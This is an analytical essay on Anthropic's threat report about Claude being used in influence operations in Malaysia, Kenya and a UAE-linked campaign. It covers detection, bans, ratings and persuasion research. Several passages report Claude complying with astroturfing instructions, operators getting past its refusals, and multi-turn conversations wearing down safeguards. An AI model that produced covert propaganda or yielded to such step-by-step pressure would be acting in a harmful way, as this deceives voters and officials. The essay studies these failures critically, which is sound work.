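A refusal in the Central African case seems to have achieved more. The operator asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The result was still propaganda, but it no longer identified particular people as targets. This refusal worked better because it concerned the harmful part of the request, the names, and the operator could get Claude's help only by leaving them out.

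Anthropic mentions no refusals in the Kenyan or UAE-linked operations. Its case studies are short, so it may have left some out.

### What Anthropic's rules prohibit

For years, Anthropic banned all campaign and lobbying content, but it dropped that rule from 15 September 2025, before any of the dated activity in the three cases. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that users said the ban had also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rules prohibited uses that are deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, as well as voter and campaign targeting. All three operations broke the rule on deception, and the Malaysian voter profiles also broke the one on targeting.

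Anthropic has since revised the policy again. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded an effective date of 12 November 2026 for the new version, two months after the threat report appeared. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now describes much of what the three operators did. Among other things, it prohibits using Claude to:

- create fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organisations that mislead people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held, with astroturfing as one of the examples
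- hide who sponsors messages meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers, which would cover the UN speeches
- build or maintain tools for deceptive campaigns, or sell them as a service, as the Malaysian platform's operators did
- compile dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them
- spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties or policies.

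The new policy seems to have dropped the separate ban on voter targeting, which does not appear in its election section. The rule on tools would still cover a platform with a thousand fake accounts, but a party might now be allowed to use Claude to decide which constituencies should receive its openly sponsored leaflets.

### Why it is hard to refuse one request at a time

A model can fairly easily apply a ban on all campaign content because the topic is visible in the request, but a ban on deception is harder to apply because the deception often happens later and somewhere else. For example, someone who requests 50 versions of a message about electricity prices could post them from one company's own account over the next year or from 50 accounts set up to look like unrelated people, and the text might be identical in both cases.

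People also do much of the work in these three cases for honest reasons. Pollsters combine census data with election results, and marketing agencies build dashboards to manage their clients' accounts. Lobbyists keep notes on members of parliament, and human rights groups help witnesses write short speeches. If Claude refused all such requests, it would turn away far more honest users than propagandists.

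Going back to the old ban would not solve the problem either. The 2025 influence-as-a-service network used Claude while that ban was in force, so its operator either got past Claude's refusals or triggered few of them.

In Anthropic's own tests, Claude handled single prompts better than longer conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic gave two models 600 single prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake. When Anthropic simulated longer conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, the figures fell to 94% for Opus 4.7 and 90% for Sonnet 4.6.

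A failure rate of 6% or 10% is a serious weakness against a persistent operator, who may be satisfied if ten out of a hundred conversations succeed. Real rates could be higher or lower, because the conversations were simulated and Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions when it deploys a model. Those extra checks can also cover several requests together, which matters when a single request reveals so little.

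Still, some requests were unambiguous. The Malaysian operator had Claude work on software to hide fake accounts from detection, which has few honest uses. The doctrine file gave Claude the UAE-linked operator's overall aim in every session, so Claude did not have to infer it from one task. That aim alone might not have justified a refusal, because people can campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood openly and lawfully. But it was a reason to look closely at a request for testimony in someone else's name.

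The Kenyan instructions are the hardest to excuse. A shop might ask for posts that sound natural, but this operator explicitly told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign, which is close to a definition of astroturfing. Anthropic does not explain why Claude complied.

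## How did Anthropic find and stop the operations?

Anthropic found the Malaysian and UAE-linked operations through its own monitoring, and the Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Anthropic cut off each operator's access to Claude. The fake accounts and websites were on other companies' systems, and there appears to be no public evidence that any of those companies took them down.

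### What an AI developer can see

An operator who wants Claude's help has to send it the relevant text, and Anthropic can examine what its users send. Anthropic could therefore read the UAE-linked operator's doctrine file even though the operator kept it on a private platform.

A social media company usually notices an operation only after its posts are circulating. It can see which accounts log in from the same device and how many people view a post, but not the instructions behind the post. X could have discovered that a group of Kenyan accounts belonged together, but Anthropic had the request to make the posts look spontaneous, which is much better evidence of an intent to deceive.

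An AI developer can also connect material that looks unrelated to outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) described an operation that posted short comments on X and placed long articles criticizing the United States on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale before becoming an investigator at OpenAI, said his team could not have connected the tweets with the articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

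Anthropic says its own visibility ends once an operation is live. After that, it relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting. It may still see results that the operator brings back to Claude, such as the view counts on the Malaysian dashboards, but these are only the operator's figures. It also misses whatever the operator plans on the phone or drafts with another company's model. This gap is probably common, because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform.

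Anthropic says it often sees an operation early enough to disrupt it "before it gets off the ground". None of these three cases is a clear example, because Malaysia Pulse was already publishing, fake Kenyan accounts were already praising the energy minister, and the UAE-linked front NGO had already published reports. The Malaysian case comes closest, since Malaysia Pulse's YouTube channel had only one video.

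In the French case, Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build an authentic audience. But the network's sites published almost identical articles on 11 September 2025, and the disruptions in Anthropic's report began in December, so the network must have been live for at least eleven weeks. That was long enough to publish a large share of its articles. Anthropic seems to be judging "early" by the size of the audience rather than by how long the operation had been running.

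### How the three cases came to light

Anthropic says it found the Malaysian operation through "internal detections" and the UAE-linked one through "internal investigations", but it doesn't define either term. The first suggests that software raised an alert, and the second that analysts came across the account while following a lead, but the difference may only be stylistic.

Anthropic found seven of the nine influence cases through its own work. It found the other two, in Kenya and the Central African Republic, through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

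Anthropic says OpenAI's tip concerned "recidivist activity on their platform". In this context, a recidivist is normally someone who returns after being banned. If OpenAI used the word that way, the Kenyan operator had returned to ChatGPT after at least one ban. Many people use more than one chatbot, so the ban may not be why the operator used Claude.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI told Anthropic. The tip may have included email addresses and sample posts, or only a warning about a type of activity. Anthropic says it then investigated "suspected coordinated inauthentic behavior in Kenya", which fits either.

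OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the Kenyan activity, so there seems to be no public record of when it first banned the operator or what the operator had done with ChatGPT. The contents list of OpenAI's February 2026 report includes no case run from Kenya, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China.

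OpenAI's closest published parallel is *Rwandan election content* (2024), which described a set of ChatGPT accounts that produced batches of short partisan comments, typically with hashtags, before Rwanda's elections. Various X accounts then posted the comments, some at very high volume. Researchers at Clemson University in the United States gave OpenAI the initial lead. So outsiders who studied the published posts noticed the operation before OpenAI did, even though an AI developer can supposedly see such activity earlier.

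Small text operations may be especially easy for a developer to miss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. The Kenyan operator's instructions were less ambiguous, yet Anthropic's account suggests that the company did not investigate until OpenAI contacted it.

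Social media companies send tips to AI developers too. Meta alerted OpenAI to a Russian network aimed at African audiences, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command. The network had used ChatGPT to write posts and commentary for an invented academic called "Dr. Manuel Godsin". After Meta saw the network on its platforms, OpenAI could find the account used to write the network's material.

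### Bans, detection and indicators

Anthropic describes its response to each operation in a few sentences. The last column of the table gives the best public indication of when each operation was active.

| Operation | Access removed | New detection | Indicators | Dated clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | One account | No separate description; Anthropic used the indicators to map the operation and disrupt future misuse | Published | Malaysia Pulse domain registered on 10 May 2026 |
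| Kenya | One account and its "organization" | Built around the operator's behaviour | None mentioned | Posts about a tariff withdrawal announced on 3 June 2026 |
| UAE | "An account" in one passage, "the accounts" in another | Built around the operator's behaviour | Shared with industry partners | Hashtag campaign on 4 June 2026 |

Detection based on behaviour relies on recognising a recurring way of working. A banned user can open an account under a new name but may not bother to change a routine that works. Anthropic doesn't publish the patterns it looks for, which is sensible because operators would change them. In Kenya, one plausible pattern would be repeated batches of exactly 50 posts, each with a character count.

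A system that looked only for the template might also flag honest marketers, since the Kenyan operator used the same template for shops. It would presumably need other evidence, such as an instruction to hide who was behind the posts. An operator who knew this could leave the instruction out, although the posts might then be less convincing.

Indicators help other companies act on what Anthropic found. X could check which other accounts shared connections or behaviour with a fake account on the Malaysian list, so even a partial list might expose much of the network. A hosting company could identify the customer behind a server address. The list also includes code repositories, where programmers store software online. Closing one would remove one copy of the platform's code, although the operators could well have another.

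In the UAE case, Anthropic shared the indicators privately, without naming the recipients. This gives the operator less warning, but the public can't tell whether anyone used the information. Anthropic doesn't say whether it reported the fake Kenyan accounts to X.

### When did Anthropic act?

Anthropic gives no ban date for any of the three operations and does not say when the operators started using Claude. It could presumably have given both. For a commercial surveillance platform in the same report, it says it banned the account in June 2026.

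Dated events help narrow down when Anthropic banned the operators. Anthropic's description implies that the Malaysian operators were still using Claude when Malaysia Pulse went online. If so, Anthropic banned them between 10 May and the end of August. It probably banned the Kenyan operators between 3 June, when the minister announced the tariff withdrawal, and the end of August.

The date of the UAE ban is harder to estimate. The operator must have written testimony meant for the Human Rights Council's June session before the session closed on 7 July, but could have started months earlier. The accounts could also have run the June hashtag campaign after losing access to Claude, so the campaign does not show that the ban came after it.

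These gaps make it hard to judge how well Anthropic's monitoring works. Catching the Malaysian account within two weeks would be impressive, but it would be a serious failure to miss the UAE-linked account for half a year while the same mission statement appeared in hundreds of sessions. The number of sessions doesn't show how long that account was active, because a busy user could get through hundreds in a few weeks.

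### What a ban leaves in place

When Anthropic says it "disrupted" an operation, it has at least removed the operator's access to Claude through the accounts it found. Removing access doesn't delete anything that Claude has already produced.

The Malaysian operators could have kept the most, including the targeting system, the dashboards and the voter records. The UAE-linked operator could probably use its doctrine file with another company's model with little adjustment, and anyone who had already received a dossier would still have it. The Kenyan operator had the least to rebuild, since almost any chatbot can turn talking points into 50 short posts.

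X, YouTube and the companies that hosted the Malaysian platform's websites don't appear to have said publicly that they removed accounts or channels connected with these cases, though they may have done so without announcing it. Anthropic doesn't report any removals either, although it says it uses data from other companies to learn what happens after content leaves Claude.

X does sometimes act on lists of suspicious accounts. In the Philippines, it suspended 24 of 25 accounts in a disinformation campaign against President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., according to PressOne.PH, a news site that had investigated the campaign. PressOne.PH had by then identified nearly a hundred accounts in the network, so the suspensions it reported covered only about a quarter of them. In the Malaysian case, X would have to remove far more accounts, about a thousand.

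ABC Color reported in *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por presunta operación para manipular a votantes* (2026) that Malaysia's authorities had asked Anthropic for information. But they could have asked X about the published accounts without waiting for Anthropic's reply.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the company that Anthropic accused of selling the platform, might also be able to help. Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reported that, in a LinkedIn statement on 11 September, the company denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval". It said it was reviewing whether someone, possibly people previously associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge, and promised to file a criminal complaint once it had initial findings.

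The company that issued this denial has the same name as the one in Anthropic's report, which makes the Turkish press's explanation that Anthropic confused two similar names less convincing. Who ran the platform also affects whether it can return. If former associates ran it, they may still have the software and BBS may be unable to shut it down, whereas BBS could presumably switch off a platform it ran itself.

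### Operators who come back

Anthropic doesn't report that any of the three operators has returned to Claude, but its evidence from other cases suggests that returning is fairly easy. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian operators registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location.

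Exposure can still change how an operation works. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Stop News, a Russian operation it and Meta had previously exposed, had returned. OpenAI found that the operators now asked ChatGPT for far fewer images and more text, including French scripts for short news-style videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, also found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after the two companies' reports. But the operators also used other companies' AI tools, so OpenAI could see only part of their output.

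Websites can also return quickly under new names. In October 2024, Singapore ordered internet providers to block Alamak.io, one of ten sites that it called inauthentic. According to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, a site called Asianews.io appeared three days after the announcement, and several signs suggested that the same people ran it. Malaysia Pulse would be similarly easy to replace because it had no real reporters and little history.

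Publicity may have hurt the Malaysian seller more than losing its Claude account, because clients who pay for covert help have good reason to avoid a platform whose websites and fake accounts are publicly listed. The Kenyan marketer has less to lose from publicity, since the published name, Elkins Marketer, is only a persona that the operator can replace.

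## Did the operations reach or persuade anyone?

Anthropic found almost no sign that real audiences responded to the Kenyan or Malaysian operation. It could not confirm whether the UAE-linked testimony and dossiers reached their intended readers. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of the three operations changed anyone's opinion.

### Testing the three ratings

Anthropic put the Kenyan operation in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it saw the activity only among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform. Claude had formatted the posts for several platforms, so the operator presumably planned to publish more widely or wanted to offer clients that option, but the scale rates only observed spread. Anthropic does not say whether it looked for the posts on Facebook or TikTok, and it would have had little chance of finding them in private WhatsApp groups,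 so the operation may have spread further than the rating suggests.

Anthropic also wrote that the campaign failed "to reach or influence any real people". This is hard to reconcile with the local influencers, who are real people and presumably have some real followers. Category One could still be right if those followers belonged to a single community that already supported the government. But an influencer who usually advertises shops probably has a more mixed audience, and reaching several communities on one platform would make the operation Category Two.

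OpenAI was more careful when it gave a Category One rating to an operation that spread false claims on X about ChatGPT user data. It reported no evidence of breakout and said most of the posts got little or no observable engagement, which leaves open the possibility that people read them without visibly reacting.

The Malaysian operation received a Category Two rating because its assets were on several platforms, with no evidence that they had spread into authentic communities. The facts only just support this rating, because the only assets Anthropic describes outside X are the new Malaysia Pulse site and its nearly empty YouTube channel.

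However, the Breakout Scale rating can't show whether the artificial views brought in new readers. In Nimmo's Category Five, a politician brings an operation's content to a new audience. In Malaysia, the operators were promoting a politician's own account, which already had an audience. The extra views may have brought him no new readers, or they may have led X's software to treat his posts as popular and show them to more people.

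The UAE-linked operation's Category Three rating is the hardest to justify, because the reason Anthropic gave fits only Category Two. Anthropic also applied the boundary between the two categories inconsistently in other cases. It gave the Iranian opposition media a Two, although they used television and radio as well as several social networks. It gave the man in Bangladesh a Three for videos on several platforms, although it found no evidence that the videos had reached a wider audience. Different analysts may have rated different cases.

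Ratings can also change when outsiders investigate. OpenAI first put the Russian operation Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with UK-based websites. Researchers, including the French agency VIGINUM, then showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious and that the operators had added content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered the rating to Category Two.

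An operation can be correctly rated Category Three without reaching a large audience. *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, described an operation whose operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Three, although most of its posts got few views.

### Why view counts mislead

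The largest audience figure in the three cases, millions of likes and views for one Malaysian official's account, comes from the operator's own dashboards. The operator sells artificial popularity, so it has a reason to show its clients large numbers.

Even an accurate count could be misleading. Suppose the operators wanted to deliver the one million views that someone requested for the prime minister's account, and spread them evenly over 1,000 accounts that they controlled:

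1,000,000 views ÷ 1,000 accounts = 1,000 views per account

To reach a million views, each account would need to load every post ten times if the prime minister had published 100 posts, or once if there were 1,000. Software can do this automatically, so the dashboard could correctly record a million views with no human audience. Real followers would add views, but the total would not show how many.

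Replies and reposts are somewhat better evidence if they come from outside the network. OpenAI found that in a case it called "Nine—emdash Line", the only replies or reposts often came from other accounts the same operators controlled.

Even content that real people view may not spread further. By August 2025, a YouTube channel linked to Stop News had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of about 5,100 per video. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets.

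A much larger example is Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that promoted pro-China narratives. *Cheap Tricks*, a review for the network analysis company Graphika, reports that the channels drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but little organic engagement (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025). Some viewers may have absorbed the message without commenting, but the view count can't confirm this because it records only that a video played.

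### Reach and effect

The Carnegie Endowment (2020) wrote that "evidence of activity is not the same as proof of effect". It argued that to assess an effect, researchers need a baseline, a reason to connect an action to a specific change, and a way to track that change in an audience. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) set a stricter test, requiring a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the operation. By that standard, the numbers of platforms and views are only intermediate measures.

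The Kenyan case shows why persuasion is hard to measure. Suppose a poll had found that the energy minister was more popular in July 2026 than in May. He had withdrawn an unpopular tariff proposal in June, which could have made him more popular even without the fake posts. A researcher would have to compare Kenyans who saw the posts with similar people who did not, and there may have been too few readers to detect any difference.

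The UAE-linked operation is different because some of its work needed only a few readers. When the Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission on Sudan in October 2023, 19 states voted in favour, 16 voted against and 12 abstained. If two supporters had voted no instead, the resolution would have failed. In a vote that close, a dossier or speech that swayed two delegations could matter more than a million views on X. There is no evidence that the operation swayed anyone, but a low or middling Breakout rating would not rule that out.

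Category Six covers policy responses, so an investigator could in principle apply it to a dossier that influenced a diplomat's vote. But the investigator would have to learn that the diplomat had read the dossier and been influenced by it. Diplomats seldom explain their votes in that much detail, and a government that had relied on a covert dossier would have good reason not to disclose it.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also considers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities, and the information that models contain. The framework would suit a network that slowly befriends real users, but none of the three additions obviously covers a confidential dossier. For a dossier, it would be more useful to record who received it, what decision they faced and what they did next.

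### Experiments on AI and persuasion

Experiments can measure effect directly because researchers decide at random who sees what. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study also published in *Science*. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

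Conversations in the average condition raised agreement by 9.4 points. Many small shifts can produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained a month later.

In the experiments, giving the model information about the participant, such as their existing views, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. This suggests that using the Malaysian platform's voter profiles to tailor arguments would have made the arguments only slightly more convincing. But a campaign can also use profiles to choose which issue to raise and where to spend its money, and the experiments did not test those uses.

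*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. On political issues, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary people recruited online moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When they returned after training against the AI, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

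The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. This is useful to an operator who doesn't care about the truth, because the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

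In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at persuading participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. The Kenyan operator was working about a year before the August 2027 election, so even a very persuasive conversation might have had little influence on a person's vote unless someone repeated the message.

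### Why posts may work differently

Anthropic doesn't describe any conversations like these in the three operations. A Kenyan reader would have seen a short post, perhaps while looking for something else.

In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants who only read a 200-word message by an AI model also changed their views, but a conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The differences were 2.94 and 3.60 points, which implies that the message alone shifted views by about 7 points.

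So one-way text can persuade people who read it. But the study's participants were paid to take part and gave their opinions straight afterwards. A standard post on X has room for fewer than 50 words, enough for perhaps one or two claims, and a user can scroll past it in a second. An opponent may also have posted a rebuttal underneath.

Attention is probably the biggest difference. In the 2026 experiments, the median conversation on political issues lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues say is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also note that exposure to digital content varies far more than how persuasive each exposure is. In a mass campaign, a mediocre post seen by a million people is likely to persuade more people than an excellent post seen by 500.

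Fake grassroots posts may also work by changing what people believe everyone else thinks. Someone who sees 50 apparent strangers praise a minister may conclude that he is popular and that criticising him would be unwise, even if none of the posts contains a good argument. These experiments could not measure that effect, because each participant talked with a single chatbot that presented arguments. The effect could make fake accounts more persuasive than their text suggests, but only if real people see enough of them.

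### Will cheap networks find an audience?

Most of the published evidence supports the sceptics. Anthropic says most of the content it discovered across the nine cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The material reached the widest real audience where state media distributed it, including by radio and global television. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) also found no evidence of meaningful breakout to a wider audience in an operation that tried to exploit local concerns about American data centres.

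Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reached a similar conclusion from well-documented campaigns linked to Russia, China and other actors. AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the quality remained low and the campaigns still had trouble reaching organic audiences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited systematic evidence that real-world manipulation by AI was widespread or more effective than human-made content. It also reported that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That figure probably misses a lot of text, because readers have no obvious reason to flag a short post praising a minister.

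The sceptics also have a good explanation for these failures, which is that writing was rarely the hardest part of an influence operation. Claude could write posts for the Kenyan operator but could not supply accounts that people followed.

Still, the published cases are a biased sample. Investigators find careless networks more easily, and AI developers sometimes close an account before the operation can grow. A small, careful network with a loyal audience might escape notice, although one that reached millions would probably attract attention. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of reach. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, VIGINUM judged that the Russia-linked operation CopyCop had achieved very high visibility even though its posts received minimal engagement.

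Others expect AI to make these operations more effective. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) argues that they are a pressing safety concern because AI can produce content at scale and has been shown to persuade people. It cites Iranian state actors who flooded social media with AI-generated images and video to exaggerate Iran's military capabilities during the war with the United States and Israel. For the reasons above, persuasion in experiments is weak evidence that posts persuade people. The Iranian example shows that an operator can publish a great deal, but not that the content convinced anyone.

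A better argument for concern is that if each attempt takes almost no effort, an operator can fail thousands of times while waiting for one post that a journalist or politician repeats. Secondary Infektion's only jump to Category Five happened this way, without modern language models. Language models also make it easier to keep fake accounts active for years while they collect real followers.

Bans by leading AI companies may not prevent this. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available language model more persuasive by using a second model that predicted which replies would be most persuasive. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

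Simulations can be used to study large networks without deceiving real people. *IO Factory* (2026) places 1,000 simulated operators among 10,000 simulated civilians and compares the outcome with matched runs that have no operators. This supplies the missing counterfactual, but with software in place of the public. The simulation also has one operator for every ten civilians, whereas a thousand accounts in Malaysia would amount to one for every 21,000 registered voters. A strong effect in such a simulation would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of a network spread as thinly as the Malaysian one.

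Live conversation is more likely to influence people than larger batches of posts. Claude impersonated an activist for the Iranian opposition media, based on roughly 8,400 of his Telegram posts, and this is much closer to the persuasion experiments than anything Anthropic describes in Malaysia, Kenya or the UAE case. It may even have been more persuasive than the conversations in those experiments, because the activist's contacts thought they were hearing from someone they knew, while the participants were talking to strangers.

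## How far can outsiders check Anthropic's account?

Outsiders can check parts of the Malaysian case, for which Anthropic published domains, server addresses and account names, but much less of the Kenyan and UAE-linked cases. In all three, most of the evidence about who ordered or paid for the work is in records held only by Anthropic or the people involved.

### Three claims and who could verify them

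Malaysia Pulse, the fake news site, is the easiest part of Anthropic's account to test. Anthropic says the site republished articles from Xinhua and other state outlets without crediting them. A reporter could search Xinhua's archive for sentences from the site. Finding the same text under an invented Malaysian byline would confirm the deception without any help from Anthropic. It wouldn't show that Claude had rewritten the site's other articles, or that the people behind the site also ran a thousand fake accounts. To connect the site with the accounts, an outsider would need something they had in common, such as a server or a code repository, and Anthropic lists some of both.

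Traces like these tend to disappear, because an operator can delete a website in minutes and the public can no longer read an account's posts once X suspends it. Anthropic links to an archived copy of the site's YouTube channel, and archived copies of the fake accounts would be just as useful.

The central claim in the Kenya case is about an instruction to make the posts look spontaneous, which only Anthropic and the operator can see. An outsider could search X for #PowerReliefKE and might find accounts that posted similar praise within minutes of each other, but a party's real supporters also share hashtags and talking points. It would help a lot if Anthropic published one complete batch of the posts, because researchers could then search for them and see which accounts had used them. Anthropic did something similar in one of the Russian cases, where it linked to a Sputnik Africa post that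 matched Claude's text exactly.

The most important claim about the UAE-linked operation is that Emirati officials were connected with it. Anthropic inferred this from private records, which outsiders can't replace with public evidence. Anyone who finds the #SudanIslamists graphics can see that several accounts posted nearly the same image, but the posts would look the same whether an Emirati official, a Sudanese exile group or a public relations agency had ordered them.

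### Outside checks so far

A Reuters summary by Baptista and Vicens (2026), *How Anthropic says Claude was used for weapons, spying and cyber operations*, listed the report's most notable cases "as alleged by Anthropic". That wording is appropriate for claims that a reporter can't verify, and even a long list of news stories about such claims may have only one source.

As of early December 2026, no journalist, researcher or platform appears to have published a prominent examination of the indicators from the Malaysian or UAE-linked case. A less noticed one may exist, and the companies that received the UAE indicators could have checked them without saying so. Anthropic mentions no indicators for the Kenyan case, so an investigator would have to start with the screenshots, the hashtags and the name Elkins Marketer. In late November, Malaysia's regulator, MCMC, was still waiting for Anthropic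 to answer its request for information.

The Central African case had much better outside support. Anthropic says All Eyes on Wagner, the project that tipped it off, also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The project had separately reported that the Wagner Group created and funded the radio station that broadcast the material. Readers who distrust Anthropic can therefore read an investigation based on different evidence.

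Misbar's *Fake Social Media Accounts Pushing Pro-UAE Propaganda Across Africa* (2025) described an earlier case similar to the UAE operation, in which accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok posed as Somali women and lifestyle influencers, praised the UAE and attacked the Muslim Brotherhood. This makes it more believable that someone would run fake influencers for the UAE's benefit, but the article appeared almost a year before Anthropic's report and doesn't test that report's findings. It also drew on a Somali activist's thread on X, so the accounts' link to the UAE needs checking too.

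Even a careful study of public evidence may not settle whether accounts are coordinated. The news site Malaysiakini had earlier investigated 263 pro-government accounts and said it had used only publicly visible information. According to Focus Malaysia, Meta briefly suspended the site's Facebook account less than two hours after the investigation was published, citing a rule against gathering sensitive information from others. The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM, says Deputy Minister* (2025) reported that Malaysia's deputy communications minister told parliament in November 2025 that claims of a fake network promoting Anwar were unsubstantiated. Meta had said that it detected no abnormal activity on the prime minister's Facebook page. That doesn't rule out coordination among accounts elsewhere on Facebook, but outsiders couldn't see the login records that might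 have settled the question.

Public traces can also lead researchers to the wrong country. Researchers at Clemson University suspected that a small part of one network's activity came from China. Meta investigated and found links to the Royal Malaysia Police, according to SoyaCincau's *Facebook takes down massive internet troll farm in Malaysia* (2022). Meta presumably had login records that the researchers lacked, and perhaps payment records too, since the network had spent about $6,000 on advertising. This is a good reason to take a company's private evidence seriously, but Anthropic has only Claude's records and would need X's help to see who controlled the fake accounts.

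The people an operation impersonates can sometimes confirm part of it. The operators of one Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to take part. Some of these experts worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, so the Council could confirm the deception from its own knowledge. The organisations whose identities the UAE-linked operator copied could do the same, once someone told them about the copying.

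### Comparing the attributions

Anthropic's wording differs in each case, and stronger wording doesn't always come with more public evidence.

| Case | Anthropic's wording | Evidence that would be convincing | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | "Clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which "sold access" | Contracts, invoices or work by company staff on the platform | Domains, server addresses, code repositories and accounts, but no explanation of the links |
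| UAE | "High confidence" in a link to government officials | An instruction, reply or payment from an official | A description of a private file that listed officials as recipients, without their names |
| Kenya | "Plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition", with no organisation identified | A client's brief or a payment to the marketer | Political themes, hashtags and a marketing persona |

"Clear links" describes a connection, while "high confidence" describes how sure Anthropic is, so the two terms don't belong to the same scale. In US intelligence reports, high confidence usually means that a judgement is based on good information from several sources, though it may still be wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether it uses the term in that sense.

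Anthropic is more precise in its chapter on surveillance, where it assesses "with low confidence" that a China-based actor who targeted Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor rather than part of a state security agency. With a similar sentence about BBS, readers would know whether Anthropic believes the company's managers knew about the platform or only that someone connected with the company worked on it.

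Anthropic named BBS, the company in the Malaysian case, without giving a confidence level, but it withheld the names of the officials in the UAE case despite its high confidence. The Malaysian attribution is therefore easier to challenge, and BBS has denied it. In the UAE case, there is no accusation against a particular official to deny, and outsiders can't look for a connection between the officials and the operator because neither is named.

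The Kenyan attribution is the most limited and probably the best match for the public evidence. Anthropic claims little more than that the messages helped the government's side, which readers can see for themselves.

Other investigators have found stronger public evidence about sellers and clients. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how undercover reporters posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to delay an election in Chad. They recorded several meetings with a man who sold disinformation services and eventually discovered his real name. He denied any wrongdoing. Recordings let other people judge what a seller offered, although they don't prove that he could deliver it. Reporters might once have tested BBS this way, but a seller would be suspicious of new customers after so much publicity.

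The reporters on the Abu Dhabi Secrets investigation worked from leaked files of Alp Services, the Swiss firm that the UAE had hired, and the partners included Der Spiegel, Le Soir and De Standaard, according to Bridge Initiative. Several newsrooms could therefore examine the same documents and reach their own conclusions. In the UAE case that Anthropic reported, only Anthropic is known to have seen the doctrine file.

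### What Anthropic gains and risks

Anthropic benefits from reports like this one because they present it to regulators and business customers as vigilant. Some passages also make Claude look very capable. A warning that one person can now do the work of a whole office could sound like a recommendation to a potential customer. Anthropic also chooses the cases, so it can leave out failures that nobody else knows about.

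Anthropic did publish several embarrassing details, including that it relied on a competitor's tip in Kenya and that the Malaysian operator easily got around Claude's refusals. A company exaggerating to look good would probably have left these out, so they deserve more trust than claims that flatter Anthropic, such as that it often disrupts operations before they get off the ground.

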